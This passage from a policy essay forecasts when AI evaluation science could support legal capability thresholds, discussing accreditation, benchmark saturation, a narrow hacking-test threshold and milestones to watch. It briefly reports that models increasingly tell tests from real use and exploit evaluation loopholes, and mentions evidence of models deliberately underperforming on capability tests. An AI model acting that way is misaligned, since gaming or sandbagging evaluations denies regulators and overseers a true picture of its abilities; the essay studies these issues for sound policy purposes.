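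More money would help with work that many laboratories can do at once, such as running comparisons and writing new questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers, funded by an opt-in industry fee. Accreditation could then spread faster than if each laboratory had to find its own customers, though it would still need an agreed test to cover.

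A disaster might also speed up progress toward fixed thresholds. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035. It would supply evidence of harm and put pressure on lawmakers, but they might rush to adopt whatever test was available.

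### What could slow it down

New tests can become too easy before anyone has validated them. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models overtook people within 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold in the three years it usually takes to develop an ISO standard.

If all new models score high on a test, that is a smaller problem for a fixed legal threshold than for a ranking. When every new model scores above a limit of 70%, the test still correctly shows that each one is over the limit. But the law would then cover all new models, and lawmakers who wanted to single out the most dangerous ones would need a harder test.

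Changes in the models are more serious, because evidence that a score predicts harm may not hold for the next generation. The International AI Safety Report finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing harder. Major laws also usually take years to pass, so a limit that suited the models when legislators drafted it could be out of date when it took effect.

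Evidence about outcomes probably takes the longest to gather. More computing power can shorten a capability test from weeks to hours, but researchers still have to wait for people to use a model and for incidents to happen.

### A narrow threshold and a general one

Governments have begun by testing for specific dangers. The White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models covers their hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In August, its metrics and starting date were also undisclosed (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). DualChem likewise covers a single field, chemistry.

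A narrow rule might require extra safeguards for any model that can steal an administrator's password from a specified practice network. The rule would fix the starting point, the tools and the token budget, and would apply if the model's true success rate was above 50%. Fifteen successes in 20 independent attempts would be enough for 95% confidence that the rate was above 50%. The 20 attempts would cost about $3,400 if each cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy.

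Repeated attempts on one network are therefore affordable, but the result would apply only to that network. To represent hacking more widely, a laboratory would need many networks, and building ten at five months each would take one team more than four years. AI-assisted test building could greatly shorten that time. Researchers could also check the results against records of real break-ins.

Current evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability, even for a narrow skill, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues. Success on a test would therefore be a better legal basis for imposing extra duties than failure would be for granting an exemption.

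A regulator setting a general threshold would have to combine many skills and decide how much weight to give each one. To clear a model as safe, the regulator would also need confidence about dangerous tasks that nobody had thought to test. The Singapore Consensus concludes that current tests cannot reliably rule out even one specific harmful capability.

Unclear definitions are also a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". A month later, FutureSearch estimated only a 43% chance that the company had met its milestone, partly because the definition required the system to be "autonomous". More testing would not settle that disagreement unless people agreed on what "autonomous" means.

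By the mid-2030s, evaluation science could plausibly provide adequate support for a narrow hacking threshold that triggers extra duties. This guess assumes that it progresses as quickly as the work on aircraft noise, the fastest of four successful programmes, so the date is more likely to be too early than too late. Neither the forecasts nor the precedents support any date for a general threshold.

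### Milestones to watch

Several events would be good reasons to revise that guess. The dates below are checkpoints, not predictions.

| Check at | Event | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | NIST issues final versions of AI 800-2 and its uplift guidance | Slightly earlier if it does, slightly later if not |
| End of 2027 | The White House publishes the metrics in its hacking framework | Earlier if other laboratories can repeat the tests |
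| End of 2027 | At least three institutes test one agent blind and publish separate scores with full uncertainties | Earlier if the scores agree, later if they don't |
| End of 2028 | An accreditation body approves a laboratory for a named test of a frontier model's capability | Earlier if the approval survives a new generation of models |
| End of 2028 | A public body issues a frozen reference model with a certified score | Earlier if it exposes faults in laboratories' methods |
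| March 2030 | A study shows that scores on one hacking test predict real attacks or uplift across two generations of models | Much earlier if it does, later if the link breaks |

The blind comparison is the best early test because institutes could run it within months and would learn as much from a failure as from a success. If scores differed by several times their stated uncertainties even under identical instructions, the institutes would have to find the cause before accreditation could mean much.

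Another development to watch for is growth in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first phase accepts only a limited number of outside models and tasks. A later phase that included dangerous capabilities would give researchers comparable results over several years. A US decision to stop developers from sharing unreleased models with foreign institutes would delay comparisons between laboratories, as would clear evidence that leading models deliberately underperform on capability tests.

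Legislators could pass a law with a numeric limit next year without any improvement in the tests, as Washington State's voters did with THC. The list therefore leaves out the passage of such a law.
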